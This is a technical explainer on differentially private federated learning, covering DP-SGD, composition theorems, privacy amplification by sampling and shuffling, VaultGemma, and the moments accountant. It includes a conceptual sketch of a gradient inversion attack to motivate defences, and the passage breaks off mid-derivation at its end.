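# Differentially private federated learning: DP-SGD, the moments accountant and privacy amplification by shuffling

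## Background: differential privacy, federated learning and who is trusted

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with the many people or organisations who hold it. The finished model, and the messages that devices send during training, can still reveal information about the people whose data was used. Differential privacy bounds this leakage by setting a numerical limit on how far the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data.

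Most private training today is based on DP-SGD, a 2016 method that limits each training example's influence on the model and then adds random noise. The same paper introduced the moments accountant, a procedure for adding up the privacy loss over thousands of noisy steps. Researchers later proved that if a trusted party shuffles people's noisy messages to hide who sent which, the same noise protects each sender much better. These results depend on a few definitions and on who can see which messages.

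### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. A server holds the current model, which for this purpose is a long list of numbers, the parameters. The participating devices, or clients, hold the data. One round goes like this:

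1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters w.
2. Each chosen client splits its own data into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, which is the slope of the model's error with respect to every parameter, and takes a small step downhill: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; batch), where η is the step size. It may go over its data several times.
3. The client sends its altered parameters back. The data stays where it was.
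4. The server averages the returned parameters, weighting each client by its number of examples. Phones with 10, 30 and 60 examples get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average becomes the model for the next round.

If a client makes one pass over its data in a single batch, the round amounts to sending one gradient. This simpler variant is called FedSGD.

McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that participants still have to trust the server to some degree. In their example, a model's inputs are word counts, and the gradient is non-zero exactly at the words a user has typed, so anyone who holds the gradient can read off that user's vocabulary. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, a review by Google researchers, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) distinguish data minimisation, which means that each party receives only the information it needs, from anonymisation, which means that the output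 does not vary much with whether any one user took part. According to their review, the first generation of deployed systems, from 2017 to 2020, provided data minimisation but had no formal version of anonymisation.

In September 2026, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, rebuilt whole batches of training images from a single shared gradient. Suppose each neuron in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum of the input, adds a constant (the bias) and outputs zero if the total is negative. For one image x, the gradient with respect to a neuron's weights is c·x, and the gradient with respect to its bias is the same unknown c. Dividing the first gradient by the second cancels c and recovers the image exactly.

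In a batch, the contributions of all the images add up, so the division recovers an image only at a neuron that no other image switched on. Earlier attacks of this kind stopped after recovering these images. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, the server has the model, so it can also compute a recovered image's share of the gradient and subtract it. This leaves other neurons with a contribution from only one image, and the server repeats the process on them.

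A server that followed the protocol and only read the gradients it received recovered, on average, 99.7% of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs and 94.7% of a batch of 128, exactly and with the correct labels. At 256 the rate fell to 17.5%. The test network was small, with two layers and random starting weights, and the clients used FedSGD; the attack has not yet been extended to federated averaging. These figures therefore don't transfer to a phone keyboard, but they do show that averaging a gradient over a hundred images doesn't by itself make it safe. The attack also recovered unusual images first, which puts people with unusual data at greater risk. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes related attacks on language models, where gradients can expose text, and leaks that build up over many rounds.

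Secure aggregation uses cryptography so that the server learns only the sum of many clients' updates. Daly and colleagues describe versions that handle thousands of clients per round. But secure aggregation doesn't limit what the sum or the final model reveals.

### What differential privacy promises

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, the paper that introduced the moments accountant, use the standard definition. Let M be a randomised program, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

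Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one unit changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1. The term δ allows for rare failures and has to be small. A program that publishes one of a dataset's n records at random satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, which is why Abadi and colleagues want δ below 1/n.

Defining "neighbouring" datasets requires two choices. The first is whether the datasets differ by adding or removing a record or by swapping one record for another. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that an (ε, δ) guarantee for adding or removing a record implies a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for swapping one. Two papers can therefore report the same ε for guarantees that differ by a factor of two.

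The other choice, the unit of privacy, matters more. Abadi and colleagues protect one image and its label. In federated learning the natural unit is everything one person contributed. Suppose a program protects each text message with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and someone has 50 messages in the data. To remove all of them, we apply the bound 50 times, once per message, so the guarantee for the person is ε = 5.

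Once an output satisfies the definition, further processing cannot weaken the guarantee, and the guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows. Abadi and colleagues assume an observer who knows the training method, has the model's parameters and may even control all the training data except the example being protected.

The basic way to meet the definition is to add noise. The sensitivity of a function f is the most that its value can change between neighbouring datasets. If f counts the "yes" answers in a survey, its sensitivity is 1. The Gaussian mechanism publishes f(D) plus a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of σ times the sensitivity. One such release is (ε, δ)-differentially private whenever δ ≥ (4/5)·exp(−(σε)²/2) and ε < 1, according to a textbook rule that Abadi and colleagues cite. For σ = 4 and ε just under 1, the smallest δ this rule allows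 is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴.

### What an observer can infer at ε = 1 and ε = 8

Suppose an observer sees the output and tries to decide whether a certain person's record was in the input. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, prove that (ε, δ)-differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on how low the false positive and false negative rates of any such test can both be. In particular, the probability of correctly detecting that the record was included is at most e^ε times the probability of a false positive, plus δ.

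Ignoring δ, the output can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^ε, which is 2.7 for ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. An observer who starts at even odds can end up 73% sure in the first case and 99.97% sure in the second.

An (ε, δ) guarantee describes the worst program that could satisfy it, and programs built on Gaussian noise are much better than the worst. With Gaussian noise, ε = 8, a common value in the machine learning literature, therefore gives more protection than the figures above suggest, where it looks worthless. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula and a conversion table for the Gaussian case, which the table below uses. Each entry is the largest share of true members that any test can identify, at δ = 10⁻⁵, when it wrongly flags 1% or 10% of outsiders.

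| What the observer faces | 1% of outsiders flagged | 10% of outsiders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1, worst program allowed | 2.7% | 27% |
| ε = 1, Gaussian noise | 2.0% | 16% |
| ε = 8, worst program allowed | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| ε = 8, Gaussian noise | 26% | 65% |

According to Gomez and colleagues, the same entries also limit the success of other attacks. If someone could guess a private attribute 10% of the time without seeing the model, seeing it could raise their success rate to at most 16% at ε = 1 and 65% at ε = 8. An observer therefore learns little at ε = 1, but ε = 8 still allows a substantial leak in the worst case, even with the charitable reading. For an image classifier actually trained with ε = 8, Gomez and colleagues find a ceiling of 61% at 10% false flags, whereas the (ε, δ) pair alone would permit 99.95%.

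They also warn that an ε means little in comparisons without its δ. For example, Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### Privacy loss, and how it adds up

A finer description starts from one output at a time. The privacy loss at an output o is

log( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ).

The privacy loss measures how strongly that output is evidence for D over D′. The loss is random because the output is random. For example, a person might answer a yes/no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. The loss is log 3 ≈ 1.1 when they tell the truth and −1.1 when they lie, because a lie is evidence for the wrong answer. The average loss is 0.55, half the maximum.

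For the Gaussian mechanism the loss itself follows a normal distribution, with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ, as Steinke derives. At σ = 4 it is typically within a quarter or so of zero. It has no upper limit, which is why Gaussian noise cannot achieve δ = 0, but it exceeds 1 only about once in 19,000 releases. Using the whole distribution, Steinke obtains the exact trade-off:

δ = Q((ε − ρ)/√(2ρ)) − e^ε · Q((ε + ρ)/√(2ρ)), with ρ = 1/(2σ²),

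where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds z. For σ = 4 and ε = 1 this gives δ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶, about ninety times smaller than the textbook rule gave for the same noise.

Training repeats such releases thousands of times on the same data, and the privacy losses add up. Under basic composition, k steps that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (kε, kδ)-private. For δ = 0, this follows because the probability ratios multiply, so their logarithms add.

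Basic composition assumes that every step leaks its maximum in the same direction. That almost never happens. In Steinke's example with k noisy numbers, all k noise draws have to fall on the same side for the losses to reach the limit, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Normally the losses partly cancel, as wins and losses do over many coin tosses. Strong composition uses this. It adds a little extra failure probability δ′ and replaces kε by

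kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k·log(1/δ′)).

For small ε the square-root term dominates. With ε = 0.01 per step and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, basic composition gives the lower total after 10 steps, 0.10 against 0.15 for strong composition. Strong composition gives the lower total after 100 steps (0.49 against 1.0), 1,000 steps (1.6 against 10) and 10,000 steps (5.8 against 100). In this example, strong composition gives a usable guarantee for a long training run, where the guarantee from basic composition is meaningless.

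Kairouz and colleagues then found the exact worst case for k steps when only each step's (ε, δ) is known, so any tighter bound has to use the distribution of the noise. With Gaussian noise, the privacy losses of separate steps are normally distributed, and so is their sum. Sixteen releases at σ = 4 therefore give exactly the same privacy guarantee as one release at σ = 1, about ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Basic composition would give an ε of nearly 15 for the same sixteen releases, with a δ sixteen times as large. The moments accountant gives a similar improvement when each step also uses only a random sample of the data.

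### Sampling makes each step cheaper

A training step usually uses a small random batch of records. If each record enters the batch independently with probability q, a given person's record is absent from most batches, and those steps reveal nothing about that person. The observer doesn't know which steps these are.

The proof for this case fits in a paragraph. Let P be the probability of some set of outputs when the person's record is not in the dataset. Now put the record in. With probability 1 − q the batch misses it and the probability is still P. With probability q the batch includes it, and the probability is at most e^ε·P + δ. The average of the two is at most (1 + q(e^ε − 1))·P + qδ. The step therefore satisfies the definition with

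ε′ = log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

When ε is small, ε′ is close to qε, so a step that uses 1% of the data has about 1% of the privacy loss. Sampling reduces ε proportionally less when ε is larger, meaning the step has less noise. At q = 0.01, it reduces an ε of 0.1 to 0.00105 and an ε of 1 to 0.017, but an ε of 8 only to 3.4.

The privacy gained by sampling also depends on how the batch is chosen. Steinke describes a scheme that uses the whole dataset with probability q and otherwise uses no data. Each record still has probability q of being included, but sampling this way adds no meaningful privacy, because any trace of other people's data reveals that a given person's data was included too.

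### Who sees what, and who must be trusted

The definition leaves open who adds the noise. Cheu, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling*, compare three arrangements.

| Model | Who adds noise | What the analyst receives | Whom participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server, after collecting the data | Everyone's true data | The server's operator, with everything |
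| Local | Each device, before sending | One noisy report per named sender | Only the software on their own device |
| Shuffle | Each device, but less of it | Noisy reports in random order, without names | Their device, and a shuffler that keeps the senders secret |

A yes/no survey of n people can be more accurate if they trust the server with their answers. In the central model, the server counts the true "yes" answers and adds noise to the total once. At ε = log 3 ≈ 1.1, Laplace noise (drawn from a two-sided exponential distribution) with standard deviation 1.3 is enough. The published count is typically off by one or two, whether the survey covers a thousand people or a billion.

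In the local model each person runs the 3/4–1/4 scheme described earlier, which has the same ε. The analyst receives Y "yes" reports and estimates the true number as 2Y − n/2. Each report carries an independent error, and these errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the estimate grows like √n rather than n. It is 0.87√n, or 87 people in a survey of 10,000 and 866 in a survey of a million. As a share of the population the error shrinks with n, so the local model is workable for a company with hundreds of millions of users that wants to count a common answer, but hopeless for counting a rare one. A cleverer scheme won't remove the gap with the central model, since Cheu and colleagues cite proofs that any local method must have an error of order √n/ε, while the central model needs only 1/ε.

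The shuffle model recovers most of the accuracy. If the reports arrive without names and in random order, the analyst learns only the number of "yes" reports, so hiding each person within that total is enough. In the protocol of Cheu and colleagues, on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² people answer at random and everyone else answers truthfully. Neither that number nor the resulting error depends on n.

The drawback is reliance on the shuffler. With a million participants, each device in this protocol can use a local guarantee of around ε₀ = ln n ≈ 14, which gives almost no protection if the senders' names leak. A mix network can reduce this reliance by passing messages through a chain of servers that each strip a layer of encryption and reorder the messages, and only one server in the chain needs to be honest.

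Federated learning fits into the same scheme, with model updates in place of survey answers. Daly and colleagues note that when the server adds noise to the combined update, the noise protects participants from anyone who later obtains the model. Participants still have to trust the server to add it. Daly and colleagues also describe a hybrid in which every device adds a little noise and secure aggregation reveals only the noisy sum. This protects against a server that follows the protocol but tries to infer private information from what it receives.

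### Two meanings of shuffling

In the shuffle model, the shuffler permutes messages from different people to hide who sent which. Machine learning engineers also use "shuffling" to mean putting the training examples in random order before splitting them into batches. This affects only the step at which each example is used. It isn't meant to hide identities, and the party doing the training may already hold all the data.

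Abadi and colleagues shuffled in the second sense. For efficiency, their code permuted the examples and cut them into groups of equal size, so every example appeared exactly once per pass over the data. Their privacy analysis instead assumed that each example entered each group independently with probability q, which means an example could appear more than once in a pass or not at all. The sampling argument above covers only this independent sampling.

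## Training with clipped and noised gradients

DP-SGD is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with two additions: it limits the length of every example's gradient, and it adds Gaussian noise to their sum. The parameters θ start at random values. The engineer chooses a step size η, a clipping bound C, a noise multiplier σ, an expected group size L and a number of steps T. Abadi and colleagues call the group of examples used in one step a lot. Each step goes like this:

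1. Include each of the N training examples in the lot independently, with probability q = L/N.
2. For every example in the lot, compute its own gradient g.
3. Replace g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of g. A gradient no longer than C stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients. To every coordinate of the sum, add an independent normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
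5. Divide the result by L to get the noisy average g̃.
6. Move the parameters: θ ← θ − η·g̃.

After T steps the algorithm outputs θ, and an accountant computes the total ε and δ from q, σ and T.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a lot contains three examples, and C = 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Second | (−0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (−0.8, 0) |
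| Third | (−0.6, −0.6) | 0.85 | (−0.6, −0.6) |
| Sum | (1.6, 3.4) | | (−0.8, 0.2) |

With σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1. If the sampled noise is (0.5, −1.1), the noisy sum is (−0.3, −0.9), and dividing by L = 3 gives (−0.1, −0.3). With η = 0.1, the parameters move from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.03). Ordinary gradient descent would have moved them to about (0.95, 0.89). The private step moved both coordinates in the opposite direction, the first because of clipping and the second because of noise.

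Clipping ensures that adding or removing any one example changes the sum of the clipped gradients by a vector of length at most C. The step is therefore a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. Because the noise has the same spread in every direction, the privacy analysis depends only on the length of the change, not on the number of parameters.

### Why every step needs noise

DP-SGD adds noise at each training step, where clipping limits how far one example can move the parameters. Adding noise once, to the finished parameters, would be simpler, but it requires a bound on how far one example can move them over the whole of training. For a neural network there is generally no useful bound of this kind, and Abadi and colleagues point out that noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

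Because every step is private, the guarantee also covers all the intermediate models. This matters in federated learning, where devices receive a new intermediate model each round. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) improve accuracy by averaging the parameters from successive steps, which doesn't weaken the guarantee because it already covers those parameters.

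### Why clipping is per example, and what it costs

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient before averaging, so one example can move the average by at most C/L, where L is the lot size. Engineers often clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but there they can clip the batch average instead. If DP-SGD did this, one example with a huge gradient could still determine the direction of the average, so its presence could move the clipped average by up to 2C, whatever the lot size. For a lot of 1,000, clipping after averaging would therefore require 2,000 times as much noise.

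Standard software combines the gradients of a batch as it computes them, but DP-SGD needs each example's gradient before the sum. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, one gradient takes up 4 gigabytes, and storing 1,000 at once would take 4 terabytes. Implementations therefore process a few examples at a time and keep a running total. In Abadi and colleagues' experiments on colour images, the time for one pass over the data rose from about 40 seconds to 180.

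Per-example clipping also rules out batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch. With batch normalisation, one example would influence the gradients of all the others, so clipping would no longer bound that example's effect.

### Bias, noise and batch size

The average gradient of a random lot is normally unbiased, so its errors cancel over many lots. Clipping removes this property. In the worked example, the first coordinate of the clipped sum has the wrong sign, and reducing the noise wouldn't correct it.

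Increasing C reduces the bias but increases the noise proportionally. When C is very small, every clipped gradient has the same length, so each example contributes only a direction. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. De and colleagues report that earlier researchers got near-optimal results from a wide range of small values, provided they adjusted the step size to match. This suggests that noise does more damage than bias. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reports that DP-SGD hurts accuracy more on unusual examples, even within one class.

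Larger lots reduce the noise relative to the gradients. The noise in step 4 has standard deviation σC whether the lot contains three examples or 3,000, but the sum of the gradients grows. With 1,000 copies of each example above, the clipped sum would be (−800, 200) and the noise would still be about 1. However, a larger lot uses more of the data at each step, which increases both the privacy loss and the computation.

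Reducing σ instead soon weakens privacy. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) prove that for one pass over the data in M steps with shuffled batches, σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or a worst-case observer can detect a record much better than by guessing. For 1,000 steps the threshold is 0.27. Below it, the observer can get both the false positive and the false negative rate down to about 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. For a million steps the threshold is 0.19. The same lower bound holds for independently sampled batches, up to a constant factor.

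### The 2016 experiments

Abadi and colleagues tested the method on two standard image collections, with δ = 10⁻⁵ throughout. One of them, MNIST, has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They reduced each image to 60 numbers with a noisy version of principal component analysis, then trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on lots of 600 images. The network classified 90% of the test images correctly at ε = 0.5, 95% at ε = 2 and 97% at ε = 8. The same network trained without privacy reached 98.3%.

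CIFAR-10 is a harder dataset, with 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes. Accuracy was 67% at ε = 2, 70% at ε = 4 and 73% at ε = 8, against about 80% without privacy. Abadi and colleagues' software could not efficiently compute per-example gradients for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. They therefore trained those layers on a similar dataset, CIFAR-100, which they treated as public, and used DP-SGD only for the later layers. The 80% baseline also trained only the later layers on CIFAR-10. The same architecture reached about 86% when all its layers were trained without privacy, and the best networks of the time reached 96.5%.

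A larger hidden layer did not reduce accuracy on MNIST, although more parameters mean more total noise. Even so, many researchers later assumed that private training needed small or specially designed networks.

### Image classification since 2016

De and colleagues showed in 2022 that large standard networks also work, if the engineer tunes them for private training. They started with a 40-layer network that reached 50.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, measured on images held back from the training set, and added one change at a time:

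| Change | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|
| Normalise within each image instead of across the batch | 66.3% |
| Increase the batch from 256 to 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Standardise the weights of the convolutional layers | 71.2% |
| Use 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Average the parameters over successive steps | 79.7% |

The altered copies are random crops and mirror images. The algorithm averages the gradients of all 16 copies of an image before clipping, so each original image still contributes one clipped gradient and the privacy loss stays the same. With 32 copies and a batch of 16,384, about a third of the dataset at every step, accuracy on the official test set reached 81.4%. The best earlier result was 71.7%, at ε = 7.5.

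| Private training on CIFAR-10 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues, first layers from CIFAR-100 | – | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| De and colleagues, no other data | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| De and colleagues, pretrained on ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

Without privacy or extra training data, the 40-layer network exceeds 95% accuracy, so privacy lowers accuracy by about 14 percentage points at ε = 8 and nearly 40 at ε = 1. In July 2026, *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* still used De and colleagues' results as its benchmark for DP-SGD. Its method reached 83.0% at ε = 1, but it protects only the images, not their labels, so the two guarantees aren't comparable.

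The accuracy gap is wider on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 without extra training data. According to *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), such a run took four days on 32 H100 processors, and the best result at that ε was 39.2%.

Techniques tuned on CIFAR-10 also don't transfer reliably to other datasets. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) tested De and colleagues' changes on chest X-rays and on retinal scans for diabetic eye disease. Normalisation helped in most cases. Larger batches and altered copies of each image generally helped on the X-rays but not on the retinal scans, perhaps because the retinal dataset is only about a sixth as large.

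### Scaling laws and VaultGemma

Engineers who train language models use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs, to divide a computing budget between model size and the amount of text. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, fitted such laws for private training. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. Because learning depends mainly on the noise in the average gradient, which is proportional to σ/L, they could train every model with batches of 1,024 and then calculate which combinations of ε, batch size and dataset size would produce the same noise.

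The best private models were much smaller than ordinary ones. With a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 10⁸ parameters, compared with 10¹⁰ without privacy. The computation saved by using a smaller model is used to process more text. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, but a good ratio for private training with ε between 1 and 10 is usually between 1,000 and 100,000.

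More computing power also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the best achievable loss levels off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Lowering it further requires data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, ε ≈ 10 and about 10²³ operations.

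Google used a refined version of these laws to train *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters. Its developers described it as the largest openly released model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 TPU chips, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The total was 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, which is well inside McKenna and colleagues' range.

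The batch had to be this large to keep the noise small relative to the gradient. The noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of only about a millionth of C per coordinate. Across a billion coordinates, the noise vector is about 0.04C long, while the average clipped gradient can be at most C long. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, the noise vector would be about 19C long, far longer than the gradient.

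The unit of privacy is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is much less than one person's data and may be less than a document. The data pipeline split long documents across several sequences and could include the same document up to seven times, counting each copy as a separate unit. For a document that fills five sequences, the guarantee weakens to ε = 10, with a larger δ. A guarantee for everything one person wrote would be weaker still or need much more noise.

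Private training greatly reduces model quality. On ARC-E, a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8%, compared with 71.3% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size and 51.1% for GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the trivia test TriviaQA, they scored 11.2%, 39.8% and 6.0% respectively. VaultGemma's developers put the gap at roughly five years of progress. Privacy may not explain all of the difference from Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of text that the three models generated. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43%, Gemma 3 52% and GPT-2 28%. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and GPT-2 39.1%.

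VaultGemma seems to memorise much less of its training data than ordinary Gemma models do. Its developers prompted it with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no matches, even allowing for small differences, whereas every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some passages.

### Does pretraining on public data hide the cost?

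Engineers can recover most of the lost accuracy by first training a model without privacy on public data, then using DP-SGD only to adapt it to the private data. On ImageNet, De and colleagues reached 86.7% at ε = 8 this way, after pretraining on four billion labelled images from an internal Google collection. The same network reached 88.5% when they adapted it without privacy.

In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object that such results overstate both the privacy and the usefulness of the method. The guarantee covers only the data used for adaptation, so the model can still memorise and repeat its pretraining data. People don't always intend what they put on the web for this use. Someone may publish a phone number with a research paper so that colleagues can call about it. If a model sold as "private" repeats the number, that person will not be satisfied to hear that the guarantee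 didn't cover pretraining data.

Their second complaint is that the benchmarks overlap with the pretraining data. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet already recognises cats and aeroplanes and learns little from the private stage. They also note that pretraining works best for very large models, which don't fit on a phone, so people have to send their data to a company's servers to use the model and lose privacy in another way.

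The usual reply is that much of what a model needs to learn isn't sensitive. Chat messages follow the same grammar whoever writes them, so a model can learn that grammar from public text and save the privacy budget for the rest. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) adds that the public data can be unlabelled or quite different from the private data, and that private adaptation of language models has reduced accuracy only modestly.

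Mokhtari and colleagues' results on medical images are a test of this reply, because the images look nothing like everyday photographs. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, which is 50% for guessing. At ε = 3, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 79.2% on the retinal scans, compared with about 67% for the best network without public data. On the chest X-rays, pretraining gave no advantage at the same ε. The best pretrained network scored 82.0%, and a network built on hand-designed image features scored 82.2% without public data. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* describes a more controlled test, which used rotation to make the private images differ from the public ones. As the angle increased, the accuracy of a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 37%.

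So public data can help even when it looks very different from the private data, but the CIFAR-10 results are a poor guide to how much. The privacy objection applies however accurate the model is. VaultGemma's developers accept it and give it as a reason for private pretraining, warning that private adaptation alone can create "a false sense of security". Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully curated data, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use. Private adaptation remains a practical option for companies with their own sensitive data. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for this purpose and described its goal narrowly as protecting the adaptation data from extraction.

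### The privacy cost of tuning

DP-SGD has several settings, including C, σ, L and η, and accuracy depends heavily on some of them. Engineers usually try many combinations and keep the best, which can also leak information. If the best step size would have been different without one person's record, a model trained with that step size reveals something about the record.

Published results often leave out the privacy loss from tuning. De and colleagues state that they don't count it, and *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) reports that it is still common to tune exhaustively and give the ε of a single run. Abadi and colleagues did estimate this loss in 2016. They tried no more than a hundred settings, but calculated that an engineer could try 6,700 with a privacy loss of ε = 4 for the validation data and a drop in accuracy of at most one percentage point.

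Adding up the privacy loss of every training run gives a valid bound, but a looser one than necessary if the engineer publishes only the best run. Drawing the number of runs at random, independently of the data, allows a tighter bound. If the number is fixed at 100, the best run is mediocre only if all 100 are. One record can change the probability of each run being mediocre by a factor of e^ε, so the factors can multiply to e^(100ε), a total privacy loss of 100ε. When the number is random, a mediocre best result most likely comes from a small number of runs, so fewer factors multiply.

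According to *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024), Liu and Talwar used this idea in 2019 to show that the total ε for a whole hyperparameter search can be as low as three times the ε of a single run. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) reduced the factor to two by drawing the number of runs from a different distribution. Both factors apply to runs with δ = 0, but the 2021 paper also gives a version suited to DP-SGD. If the factor of two carried over unchanged to DP-SGD, a result published at ε = 8 would have ε = 16 once the search was counted.

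Such bounds can't be improved much in general, since *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* constructs a case in which the true privacy loss nearly reaches the bound. The 2021 result also assumes that the engineer picks each combination of hyperparameters at random, so its bound doesn't cover searches in which the results of earlier runs guide what to try next, as many engineers' searches do.

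## The moments accountant

Strong composition bounds the total privacy loss of a DP-SGD run using only an ε and a δ for each step, so it can't use the noise distribution. The moments accountant computes a curve for each step from that distribution, adds the curves, and converts the sum to ε and δ only at the end. For a run of 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues proved ε = 9.34 with strong composition and ε = 1.26 with the accountant.

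### The log moment

Let c(o) be the privacy loss at output o. For every λ > 0, define

α(λ) = max log E[exp(λ·c(o))],

where E is the average over the outputs of M(D). The maximum runs over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, in both orders, and over everything the step might have received from earlier steps. Statisticians call the average inside the logarithm the moment generating function of the loss. The exponential gives large losses extra weight, and a larger λ gives them more.

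In the yes/no survey where respondents answer truthfully with probability 3/4, the loss is log 3 with probability 3/4 and −log 3 with probability 1/4. Then α(λ) = log(¾·3^λ + ¼·3^(−λ)). Dividing by λ puts this on the same scale as ε. The ratio α(λ)/λ is 0.85 at λ = 1 and 1.07 at λ = 10. It approaches the average loss, 0.55, as λ shrinks to zero and the largest possible loss, 1.10, as λ grows, so a larger λ gives more weight to high losses.

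For plain Gaussian noise the loss is normal with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ², and the standard formula for the exponential of a normal variable gives

α(λ) = λ(λ + 1)/(2σ²).

Here α(λ)/λ grows without limit, because the loss has no maximum.

### Adding up adaptive steps

Suppose training has two steps, with outputs o₁ and o₂. The second step may depend on o₁ in any way. In DP-SGD, for example, it computes the gradient at the parameters that the first step produced. The privacy loss for the pair is still the sum c₁ + c₂, where c₂ is the loss of the second step given o₁.

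Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proves additivity by averaging over the second output first. In the notation used here, the argument is

E[exp(λ(c₁ + c₂))] = E[exp(λc₁) · E[exp(λc₂) | o₁]] ≤ E[exp(λc₁)] · exp(α₂(λ)) ≤ exp(α₁(λ) + α₂(λ)).

The first inequality holds because α₂(λ) is a maximum over every possible output of the first step. Taking logarithms gives α(λ) ≤ α₁(λ) + α₂(λ), and the same argument extends to any number of steps. For T steps with the same noise and sampling, the total α(λ) is at most T times that of one step.

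The accountant can therefore be a short list of running totals, one for each λ. After each step, the program adds that step's α(λ) to the total for that λ. Abadi and colleagues found that values of λ up to 32 were enough for their settings.

### One tail bound at the end

Markov's inequality turns the total back into a guarantee. If a quantity is never negative and averages A, it reaches t with probability at most A/t. For example, if the average income is 30,000, at most a tenth of people can earn 300,000 or more. Applied to exp(λc), the inequality gives

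Pr[c ≥ ε] = Pr[exp(λc) ≥ exp(λε)] ≤ exp(α(λ) − λε).

Now let B be the set of outputs whose loss is at least ε. Any output outside B is at most e^ε times as likely under D as under D′. For any set S of outputs, then,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + Pr[M(D) ∈ B].

This is the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy with δ equal to the last term. The bound on that term holds for every λ, so we can choose the best one:

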